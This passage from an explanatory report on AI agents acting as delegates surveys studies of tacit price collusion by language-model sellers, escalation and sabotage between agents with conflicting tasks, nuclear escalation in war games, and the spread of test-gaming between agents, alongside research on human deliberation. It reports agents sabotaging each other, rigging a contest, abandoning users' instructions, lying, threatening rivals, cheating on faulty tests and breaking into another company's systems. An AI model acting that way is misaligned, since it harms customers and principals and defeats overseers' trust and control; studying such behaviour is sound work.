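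There is less evidence about delegates that betray their own principals. Two delegates from one supplier might add the supplier's $5 payment service to a bicycle sale when neither Ann nor Ben needs it. In an Anthropic experiment with conflicting tasks, some agents gave up what their users had asked for after losing a contest the agents had devised. But most bargaining experiments don't give the two delegates a shared interest separate from their principals' interests, so they can't show how often such deals would happen.

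### How retaliation keeps prices high

Suppose Ann and Ben each own one of a town's two petrol stations. If both charge a high price, each earns $100 a day. If both charge a low price, each earns $60. If only one charges the low price, that owner earns $150 and the other earns $20. On any single day, each owner earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other charges.

But they compete every day. Suppose Ben charges the high price until Ann undercuts him, then charges the low price forever. If Ann undercuts him, she gains $50 on the first day and loses $40 on every day after that, so she is $30 behind by the end of the third day. If she values a dollar tomorrow at δ dollars today, she does best to keep her price high when

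40 × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 50

which means δ must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56. Ben can reason in the same way about Ann, and neither has to say a word to the other.

Fast software strengthens the threat. If the stations are open ten hours a day and Ben's software matches Ann's cut within an hour, she gains about $5 instead of $50 before the retaliation starts.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn this behaviour by themselves. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a score for every price in every situation, updates the scores from the program's profits and sometimes tries a price at random. Two programs chose among 15 prices and remembered only the prices from the previous round. They knew nothing about the market and were not told to cooperate, yet they captured 70% to 90% of the extra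 profit a monopoly would earn over competing firms. After a price cut, the programs charged low prices for a while and then gradually returned to high ones.

High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to find more profitable ones. Calvano and colleagues therefore removed the conditions that make retaliation work. Programs without memory, which could not punish a price cut, made little extra profit. When programs weighted the next round's profit at only 35% of the current round's, they captured just 16% of the possible extra profit. In theory, the threat of permanent retaliation stops working in this market when that weight falls below about 40%.

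In a typical setting, the programs took 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take 97 years if they changed prices once an hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few companies would let a program experiment for so long with real customers.

### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. Each was told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of retaliation or cooperation. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

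The wording of the prompt affected prices. When the prompt repeated that profit was the goal, total profits came close to those of a monopoly. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the prompt included a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Agents with the first prompt also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence such as a warning against drastic price cuts. The agent then charged substantially more. A shop owner who asks only for profit could therefore end up with an agent that avoids competition. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

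Other experiments show that collusion depends heavily on the sellers and on what they can see. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-R1 and told some agents to care about long-run profit and others only about the present.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
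| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results mostly fit the theory. A short-sighted seller gives little weight to future retaliation, and a seller that cannot see its rival's past prices can't tell when to retaliate. The exception is the market with three sellers, which took longer to coordinate than two sellers did but reached higher prices.

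Five sellers may not be enough to protect buyers in every market. Anthropic reports that its agents kept colluding after it removed all direct communication, using a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. However, competing sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price, and Anthropic does not say how far above cost these prices were. The evidence of collusion is much clearer in the markets with a private channel.

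Results can also vary from run to run. Huang and colleagues had three agents that could message each other sell identical goods that cost $10, with the cheapest seller winning each sale. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusive if prices rose over its ten rounds or stayed at $15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, none of five with advice to value long-term returns, and three of five when the prompt also gave the agents a patient personality. With so few runs, the differences between prompts could be due to chance.

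Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that whether the same kind of model keeps prices high depends on how a company sets it up. Agents that saw every past price and chose a new one each round kept prices high, even when the cheapest seller won every customer. Agents that worked from summaries and revised their pricing plans only every 25 or 50 rounds ended up close to the competitive price. In tests that changed one feature at a time, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices most. A marketplace could hide sellers' prices from each other's agents, but any seller could get around this by posing as a customer.

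Telling agents not to collude is a less certain remedy. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction. But *Institutional AI* (2026), which studied firms choosing how much to produce, found that a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024). According to Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

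This comparison shows what happens when competitors adopt the software together. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, a station that adopted it alone should also have been able to raise its margin. The researchers could not see which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how each station set prices. Stations may also have adopted it when margins were about to rise anyway, so the researchers used adoption across each station's brand, which is less likely to depend on conditions in one town.

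The study does not identify how the software raised margins. The programs may have learned to retaliate, or their suppliers may have designed them to avoid price wars. The software also predates language models that could set prices. The study therefore shows that pricing software can weaken competition in a real market, but not how often language models would do so.

### Markets that run on one model

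To collude without talking, sellers need to settle on the same high price and predict how the others will react to a price cut. Copies of one model might find both easier, because they tend to respond to the same situation in the same way. In Lee's experiment, Gemini agents always opened at $3.00 and Claude agents always opened at $2.50, across 220 cases for each model. In an Anthropic experiment on building a game, 18 of 30 copies of one model gave a piece of their work the same name.

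Lee tested whether this similarity leads to collusion. Four agents sold similar products that cost $1 to make. The competitive price was $1.33, and a monopoly would have charged $2.05. The agents ran on the cheapest models from four companies, with as little reasoning as each model allowed. Lee ran each market 20 times and measured how much of the extra monopoly profit the agents captured.

| Agents in the market | Extra profit captured | Average price | Runs with stable prices |
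|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | $1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | $2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | $1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | $2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | $2.08 | 20 |
| One of each | 2% | $1.41 | 5 |

Across all the markets, mixing models made no clear difference. Markets with one model captured 40% of the extra profit on average and mixed markets 31%, a gap that could easily be chance. The market with all four models was much more competitive, but that result would arise by chance about 12% of the time after adjusting for the number of comparisons. *Institutional AI* also found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Requiring competitors to use different suppliers might therefore do little to reduce collusion. Differences in the type of software may matter more, since Keppo and colleagues found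 that prices stayed near the competitive level when a language model faced a Q-learning program.

Similar behaviour doesn't always make the sellers richer. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the agents stayed at their opening price of $3.00, which was so high that each earned less than half what it would have by competing. The GPT agents also drifted to prices that drove customers away, charging more than a monopoly would have and gaining nothing from it. An investigator who looked only for unusually high profits would miss the harm to customers.

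In mixed markets, Gemini raised prices by opening high and settling high, but Claude and DeepSeek charged slightly less and took more of the sales. DeepSeek earned the most of the four models. If every seller switched to DeepSeek for that reason, the result would be the all-DeepSeek market, where sellers captured only 24% of the extra profit. Letting sellers choose the most profitable delegate could therefore weaken tacit collusion, though Lee did not test switching.

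Sharing a model can also cause failures unrelated to prices. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no way to coordinate, they all sent requests as often as 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs. Delegates that all try to book the same few flats could overwhelm a letting agency in the same way, even though each one's persistence would be reasonable on its own.

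### Whether buyers' delegates would break a cartel

Buyers will have delegates too, and if these compare every offer, a seller gains more by undercutting the rest but also loses more when they retaliate. Suppose every driver in Ann and Ben's town has a delegate that always picks the cheaper station. By charging slightly less than Ben, Ann can now take nearly the whole $200 of daily profit, so she gains almost $100 on the first day instead of $50. Once Ben retaliates, however, competition drives both stations' profits to about zero, and she loses $100 a day instead of $40. The high price is now stable if δ is at least 0.5, slightly below the earlier threshold of 0.56.

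Comparison helps much more when it brings in more sellers. If ten stations share the $200, each earns $20. One that undercuts the others gains nearly $180 on the first day and then loses $20 a day, so retaliation takes nine days to cancel the gain. Delegates that search a wider area could make a cartel harder to sustain. But German drivers could already compare local petrol prices on their phones when the stations adopted pricing software, and margins still rose.

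Private discounts may do more to break a cartel, because rivals cannot retaliate against a price cut they don't see. A buyer's delegate could ask each seller for a confidential price, and results from Bichler and colleagues suggest that hiding prices strengthens competition. But the delegate would have to keep the discount secret. If it shows one seller's quote to another to get a better offer, it also reveals that the first seller has cut its price.

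All of this assumes that delegates compare offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. The smaller version had 33 agents for buyers and 99 for businesses, and the larger had 100 and 300. Each buyer wanted particular items and features, such as a certain Mexican dish and outdoor seating. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order was worth nothing. The researchers measured welfare as the total value to buyers minus what they paid.

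When the search tool gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Welfare was lower with a more realistic search, in which agents had to write their own queries and read lists of results. The leading models still did better than a buyer who picks the cheapest business with the right menu without checking other requirements, such as outdoor seating. The weaker open-weight models lost more when the search was poor.

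Showing agents more businesses reduced welfare. When the number of search results rose from three to 100 in the larger restaurant market, welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better.

The agents also strongly preferred the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market. They almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that a business gained a 10- to 30-fold advantage when its offer arrived first. If the offers were equally good, the buyer lost nothing by taking the first, but an agent that pays before the other offers arrive cannot compare them. A seller that tried to undercut a cartel would gain little if its offer arrived second.

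These models date from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers better. A delegate could also follow a fixed rule, such as waiting ten minutes and then ranking every offer by price. The simulation didn't test whether sellers would raise prices together, because the researchers drew the businesses' prices at random and no agent learned from earlier sales.

Sellers and platforms may also learn to exploit the habits of buyers' delegates. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit shopping agents' biases. For example, if delegates usually take the first offer, a platform could charge sellers for faster message delivery, and the sellers could pass the cost on to buyers.

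## Escalation and the spread of bad conduct between agents

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (2025), which introduces a survey of risks from groups of AI agents, distinguishes three failures. Collusion is undesirable cooperation, as when sellers form a price cartel at their customers' expense. Miscoordination and conflict are failures to cooperate when cooperation would help the agents. In miscoordination, the agents want the same thing, as when two delegates from one household each book a plumber for the same leak. In conflict, they fail to cooperate because they want different things.

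Escalation can leave both sides with less than they started with, which makes it worse than an impasse over a bicycle, where both sides keep what they had.

### How a dispute gets worse

Incompatible instructions are the simplest cause of escalation. Suppose a neighbour tells their delegate to keep Friday nights quiet whatever it takes, and a bar owner tells theirs to keep the terrace open every Friday. No agreement satisfies both, and neither delegate has permission to settle for less. Each can still make progress by hindering the other, for example by filing complaints or objecting to permits.

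A delegate may also mistake an accident for an attack. If a software fault makes the bar's delegate send the same complaint three times, the neighbour's delegate may take this for harassment and retaliate. The bar's delegate doesn't know about the fault, so the retaliation looks unprovoked to it.

Threats can cause harm that neither side wants. Suppose the neighbour's delegate demands $100 and threatens to report the bar for a minor breach of its licence. The report would cost the bar $400 and take $30 worth of the neighbour's time. Once the bar has refused to pay, the neighbour gains nothing by reporting it, so the bar will believe the threat only if the neighbour's delegate cannot back down. But if the bar's delegate has equally firm instructions never to pay, the neighbour's delegate files the report and the two sides lose $430 between them. This is the same contest between tough delegates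 as before, but it does more harm than a failed deal.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes a way to limit the damage. The bar's delegate could treat the deletion of a worthless digital token as just as bad as the $400 loss. The neighbour's delegate could then threaten to delete the token instead and be just as likely to get its $100. If the bar refused, the token would be deleted and nobody would lose $400. For this to work, the neighbour's delegate must believe that the bar's delegate cares about the token, and must have some reason to prefer the harmless threat. The bar's delegate could provide that reason by giving in slightly less often to the real threat.

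Because delegates act quickly, their principals have little time to step in when a dispute escalates. Suppose the first hostile move costs the other side $1, each later move costs twice as much as the last, and each takes a minute. After ten minutes the two sides have together lost $1,023, and a person who checks messages once an hour may find out only afterwards.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

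In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on incompatible instructions, inspired by something it had seen in real use. Three copies of one Claude model worked on a shared system for four hours. Each had to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

Each agent was only following its instructions, but all the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and the agents sabotaged each other's work.

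Some runs ended by force, when one agent stopped the others from continuing. Others ended when all but one agent gave up, or when all three agreed to a truce. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, a newer and more capable model, 98% ended in a truce. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In many truces, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile aims. They apologised, repaired the damage and asked a person to intervene.

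In some runs, agents running on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 won by force before reversing what they had done and agreeing to a truce, so greater capability did not simply make the agents more peaceful. A capable agent can do a lot of harm before it reconsiders, and outside a test some of that harm may be permanent.

A truce also doesn't mean that the principals got what they asked for. At most one of the three could, because the software could end up in only one language. When the agents stopped and asked for help, nobody got the finished work until a person decided. That is probably the right result, since the mistake was in the instructions.

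In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the agents settled the matter themselves with a contest over which language performed best. One agent, working in a language called Rust, looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. When it won, the losers abandoned their own instructions. If three companies had sent these agents, two would have lost the job under rules their agents had accepted without consulting them.

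The three agents were always copies of one model, and a truce may have been easier because they reason alike. Delegates from different companies could have more trouble reaching one.

Training a delegate to stand up for its principal may also make it more aggressive. Anderson's review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), describes a simulated business competition in which Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training Claude to run a business and to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

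### Language models in war games

Most research on escalation between language models uses war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model lead eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the agents chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace negotiations to a nuclear strike. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation, and compared five models.

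All five models escalated at the start, even in games that began without an attack, and none clearly de-escalated over the 14 days. In the games without an initial attack, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Every model built up its armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose nuclear strikes, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 chose them in about 0.2% of their actions or less. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7% of the time.

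These models are now obsolete, but later ones have escalated too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites similar 2025 results from Xu and colleagues, who tested 12 newer models and found that better reasoning did not reduce the risk. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude reached tactical nuclear use or beyond in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

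Payne's games show several of the routes to escalation. After one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. The simulation also sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and revealed the change only to the side that had chosen the action, so the opponent could not tell the accident from a deliberate attack.

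Deadlines also seem to have mattered. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. The scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways, so time pressure may not fully explain the change. GPT-5.2 lost when it was restrained, which suggests why a principal might want an aggressive delegate in such a contest.

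Other war games have escalated less. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put two nuclear-armed countries into a border crisis and let the models set their own goals. The countries avoided war, even when one side, Red, received extra nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that the goal matters more than the model's character, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their models could also describe any move in their own words, whereas Payne's chose from a list.

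Models also appear more restrained when they make a single decision than when they play a whole game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios. Each model chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of its answers, and none chose an actual strike in more than 1.9%. When a model answered the same question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases, so one peaceful test result is weak evidence that a delegate will stay peaceful.

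Peaceful language is also weak evidence that a model will act peacefully. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with students in simulated international crises. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of cooperation and stability, yet all six chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The students did too, so some of the escalation probably came from the scenarios.

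The software that runs a game can also add to the escalation. Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that when a language model decides the consequences of each move, its wording can push the players towards conflict. Rivera and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for this job in every game.

Simple instructions can reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the 2024 study with a small model from Mistral. Asking it to think about de-escalation before each move cut its average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Some escalation remained, and a principal who wants to win may not add such an instruction.

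### How cheating spreads

Agents can also pick up bad conduct from each other without any dispute. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The agents had instructions to report such a problem and not to write code just to pass the test. In the main experiments, which used the model GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

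Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network contained one agent set up to cheat and 64 set up to be honest, and every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but was only 12% by the end when they posted warnings.

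The original cheater had six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 agents under test, so most of the initial 11% must have started cheating without seeing its work. One reason may be that they saw others fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test.

Catching cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw one still cheated. Behavior differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. The cheating also didn't always last, and no agent in the large networks cheated on the next problem.

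Anderson describes a similar case outside these experiments, in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a security test. The agents shared methods on a hidden message board, and one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. But OpenAI had switched off its monitoring and used models that were less likely to refuse, and the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

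Vaid's agents shared a task and lost nothing when a teammate cheated, but delegates bargain for different principals, who can lose. A tenant who overpays because a landlord's delegate invented a rival bid has a reason to complain. Such complaints might work if they come early. In Vaid's experiments, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if nobody had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if the system already had. But other landlords' delegates could earn their principals more rent by copying the lie, and a rental site that displays completed deals might spread it by making it look accepted. No experiment here has tested this with competing delegates.

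### Why ordinary bargaining is calmer

Most bargaining between language models involves little aggression. The sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' study conceded too much, and even the ruthless agents in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition mainly made the other side walk away.

The features of the setting that seem to matter most are whether the agents can harm each other and whether one can succeed only if the other fails.

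| Setting | Can they harm each other? | Are their goals incompatible? | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sale | Only by refusing or getting a bad deal accepted | No, both can gain | A deal or an impasse |
| League and Dawson, models set their own goals | Yes | Not necessarily | No war |
| League and Dawson, Red told to win | Yes | Yes | Nuclear strikes |
| Payne | Yes | Largely | Nuclear threats and strikes |
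| Anthropic's conflicting tasks | Yes | Yes | Sabotage, then usually a truce with the newest model |

The settings also differ in other ways. In a sale, it is clear from the start that the seller has its own interests, while Anthropic's agents had to work out why somebody else was changing their software. A buyer can also go elsewhere, unlike two countries with a disputed border. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

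Many disputes that people might hand to delegates resemble the more dangerous settings. Neighbours can't easily walk away from each other, and a delegate with access to email can file a complaint as easily as it can make an offer. One safeguard would be to let delegates exchange offers freely but require a person's approval for any move that would leave the other side worse off than having no deal. This would slow retaliation without slowing ordinary bargaining. It would also delay some justified moves, such as reporting dangerous wiring, and an aggressive delegate could abuse an exception for emergencies.

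## What people change when they deliberate in person

Delegates bargain from the wishes people gave them, but when a bar owner and a neighbour talk in person, those wishes may change. The owner may decide to close early after hearing about the newborn upstairs. Once the neighbour learns that the bar makes most of its money on Saturdays, they may stop minding one late night a week. Political theorists call this deliberation, and they disagree about how often it changes what people want.

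### Arguing, bargaining and following instructions

In *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000), the political theorist Jon Elster studies the assemblies that wrote constitutions in Philadelphia in 1787 and in Paris from 1789. He distinguishes arguing, where people use reasons to change each other's minds, from bargaining, where they use threats and promises. In Philadelphia, the small states did both. They argued that the states were equals and deserved equal votes, but Gunning Bedford of Delaware also warned that if the large states broke up the union, the small ones would find a foreign ally. A threat like that can work without persuading anyone that equal votes are fair.

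Arguing in public also restrains people who care only about themselves. Damele, in *Argumentation, negotiation and persuasion in constitution-making processes*, notes Elster's claim that such people may have to argue in impartial terms instead of appealing to their own interests. A bar owner who says that late music is good for the whole street can be asked how it affects everyone else there, and may have to accept a limit on the music because of the answer. Two delegates exchanging offers in private have no audience to hold them to impartial arguments.

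Elster (1986) described two views of politics. Social choice theory, which studies how groups can combine their members' preferences into one decision, takes each person's ranking of the options as given. The other view is that public debate should change those rankings, ideally until everyone agrees and nobody needs to vote.

People who speak for others face a related choice between following instructions and using their own judgement. In 1774, Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol, who had just elected him to Parliament, that he owed them his judgement and would not take binding instructions. He said that Parliament was not a congress of ambassadors from hostile interests, and that under instructions the people who decide might be 300 miles from the people who hear the arguments. His opponents thought that a member who ignored the voters' wishes was not representing them, and Burke gave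 up the seat in 1780 after losing much of the city's support. Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that neither side was entirely right. In her view, a representative has to use independent judgement in the voters' interest, but should seldom end up at odds with their wishes and owes them a good explanation when that happens.

An AI delegate with fixed instructions is like the ambassadors Burke described. It may hear about the newborn, but the bar owner, whose mind could change, isn't there. A delegate with the independence Burke wanted for representatives might decide for itself that the owner ought to care about the baby, which few owners would accept. Pitkin's standard suggests a compromise in which the delegate passes on the argument and lets the owner decide.

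### A weekend in Dallas

Much of the evidence on how far discussion changes minds comes from deliberative polls. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, invite them to discuss the issues for a weekend, and then repeat the survey. Participants read balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019. A control group of 844 answered the same questions without joining the discussions. Both groups rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Democrats and Republicans were sharply divided on 26 of them, with at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale. The table shows some of the largest shifts.

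| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

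The two parties' average positions moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. Participants who had started at 0 or 10 became more moderate on all 26. They could only move toward the middle, but they moved more than similar people in the control group.

On admitting fewer refugees, Democrats began the weekend at an average of 3.3 and Republicans at 7.1. By the end, the averages had fallen to 2.4 and 4.7. Delegates that split the difference between the original positions would have settled on 5.2, higher than either party's final average, and even skilful bargaining from those positions would not have revealed the change.

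Participants also came to like each other's parties more. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings hardly changed.

When Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again ten months later, participants' views on the 26 proposals had moved most of the way back toward their original positions (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024). The remaining shift was no longer clearly different from the change in the control group.

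Participants remained more engaged in politics than the control group. They followed the 2020 election campaign more closely and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing. Shortly before the election, they favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening", but their analysis explains little of the gap. They estimate that the changes of opinion in Dallas raised the chance of a vote for Biden by about 2 percentage points, and they find no clear effect of increased engagement and knowledge on that choice.

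The fading of opinions matters more for a delegate's standing instructions than for a one-off decision, which a group can make while the arguments are fresh. If Ann had updated her delegate on the last day in Dallas, by the next summer it would have been bargaining from opinions she no longer held, but if she had never updated it, it would not have reflected what she thought after hearing both sides.

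### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Discussion can help a group decide even if its members keep their different favourites. Suppose three parents have to choose a school's phone policy.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ban | Lunch only | No limits |
| Ben | Lunch only | No limits | Ban |
| Carla | No limits | Ban | Lunch only |

Ann and Carla prefer a ban to a lunch-only rule. Ann and Ben prefer the lunch-only rule to no limits. But Ben and Carla prefer no limits to a ban, so whatever the parents choose, a majority would rather have something else. This is a voting cycle, and it gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the parents first vote between a ban and the lunch-only rule, the ban wins and then loses to no limits. If they first vote between the lunch-only rule and no limits, the lunch-only rule wins and then loses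 to the ban.

The three policies run from strict to lax, and Carla ranks the middle one, lunch only, last because she thinks teachers would keep having to argue about when lunch ends. Suppose a teacher tells her that another school solved this with lockers. Carla still wants no limits most, but she now prefers lunch only to a ban. Lunch only then beats each of the other policies by two votes to one, although the parents still have three different favourites.

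The parents' preferences are now single-peaked, meaning each parent has a favourite point on one shared scale and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of voters, majority voting on single-peaked preferences cannot produce a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite wins. As with the residents' favourite closing times, nobody can gain by lying, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite problem does not arise.

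*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether discussion moves real groups in this direction, using nine deliberative polls on 13 issues, ranging from electricity supply in Texas to the British monarchy. For each issue, it measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single scale. In the school example, that share is two-thirds before Carla hears about the lockers and 100% afterwards.

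The share rose by an average of 10 percentage points. It rose by 14 points on the seven issues that had received the least public attention and by 12 points on three somewhat more familiar ones, but it did not rise on the three best known. The largest increase, from 52% to 80%, came when residents of the New Haven area in Connecticut discussed whether their towns should share property taxes. The options there had an obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing.

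Participants did not generally come to agree on a favourite option, and first choices became more concentrated for only four of the 13 issues. Among those who knew most about the subject at the end, the share with rankings that fitted one scale rose by about 15 points, compared with 5 points among the rest. List and colleagues take this as a sign that people were learning and thinking about the issues, not just copying the rankings of politicians they liked.

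None of these groups started with a voting cycle, because on every issue one option could already have beaten each of the others in a majority vote. But discussion changed the winning option on eight of the 13 issues. At the start of an Australian poll in 1999, 170 participants most wanted a directly elected president and 69 wanted one appointed by parliament. By the end, the numbers were 67 and 209. Delegates instructed at the start would have backed direct election, which most of its supporters abandoned during the poll. The wider Australian public, which had not spent a weekend on the question, rejected an appointed president in a referendum a few weeks later.

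### What talk adds to information

Carla could have learned about the lockers from a leaflet. If information alone changes people's minds, a delegate could brief its principal well and skip the meeting.

In the New Haven poll, half the participants discussed the local airport first and tax sharing second, while the other half did the reverse. In each half, rankings of the tax options moved towards a single scale mainly around the time of the tax discussion, so most of the effect came from the event and not from reading beforehand. But the event included sessions with experts as well as conversation between participants, so the effect can't be attributed to conversation alone.

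Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of talking and thinking more directly in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*. Two US senators helped them recruit several hundred constituents to consider immigration reform, and they randomly assigned these people to three groups. The first group watched videos and discussed hard choices about the subject online. The second watched the same videos and worked through the same choices alone, using a questionnaire. The third could watch the videos or skip them. Working through the choices alone brought clear benefits compared with just having access to the videos, and discussion brought almost twice the benefit.

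The benefits in that comparison are an average across dozens of survey questions on topics such as satisfaction, knowledge, emotions and whether people felt they had changed their minds. The average does not measure whether people became better at reaching a compromise.

Some older studies attribute more of the change to preparation. According to Minozzi and colleagues, one study of a citizens' jury, a small group that hears evidence and makes recommendations, found that attitudes changed most before the jurors began to deliberate. Another study, of town hall meetings, found that people gained most of their knowledge while preparing. But Fishkin, Siu and colleagues report that in deliberative polls that separated information from deliberation, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all.

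Participants therefore seem to gain much of their knowledge from preparing, while the evidence on what changes their opinions is mixed. The warmer feelings in Dallas probably required conversation, since people don't meet anyone from the other party by reading a briefing paper.

A delegate could still provide some of the benefit of thinking alone. In Anthropic's trials, people said in interviews what they wanted, but the interviews were not designed to make them reconsider it. Before bargaining over late music, a delegate could present the bar's best arguments to its principal and ask which of two unwelcome outcomes would be worse. The principal might resent this from an agent that is supposed to be on their side, and if the delegate chose the arguments badly, it could push them towards a view they would not otherwise hold.

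### Values that people will not sell

Bargaining usually assumes that a large enough benefit can make up for any concession. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this by asking 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students to react to hypothetical peace deals that involved compromises they opposed. Some participants held the disputed issue as a sacred value, meaning they said their people should never trade it for peace, however great the benefit. They made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

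Each participant saw one of three versions of a deal. One set of deals for the settlers was:

- Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank and take in no refugees, and there would be two states.
- The terms would be the same, but the United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- The terms would be the same as in the first version, but the Palestinians would also give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

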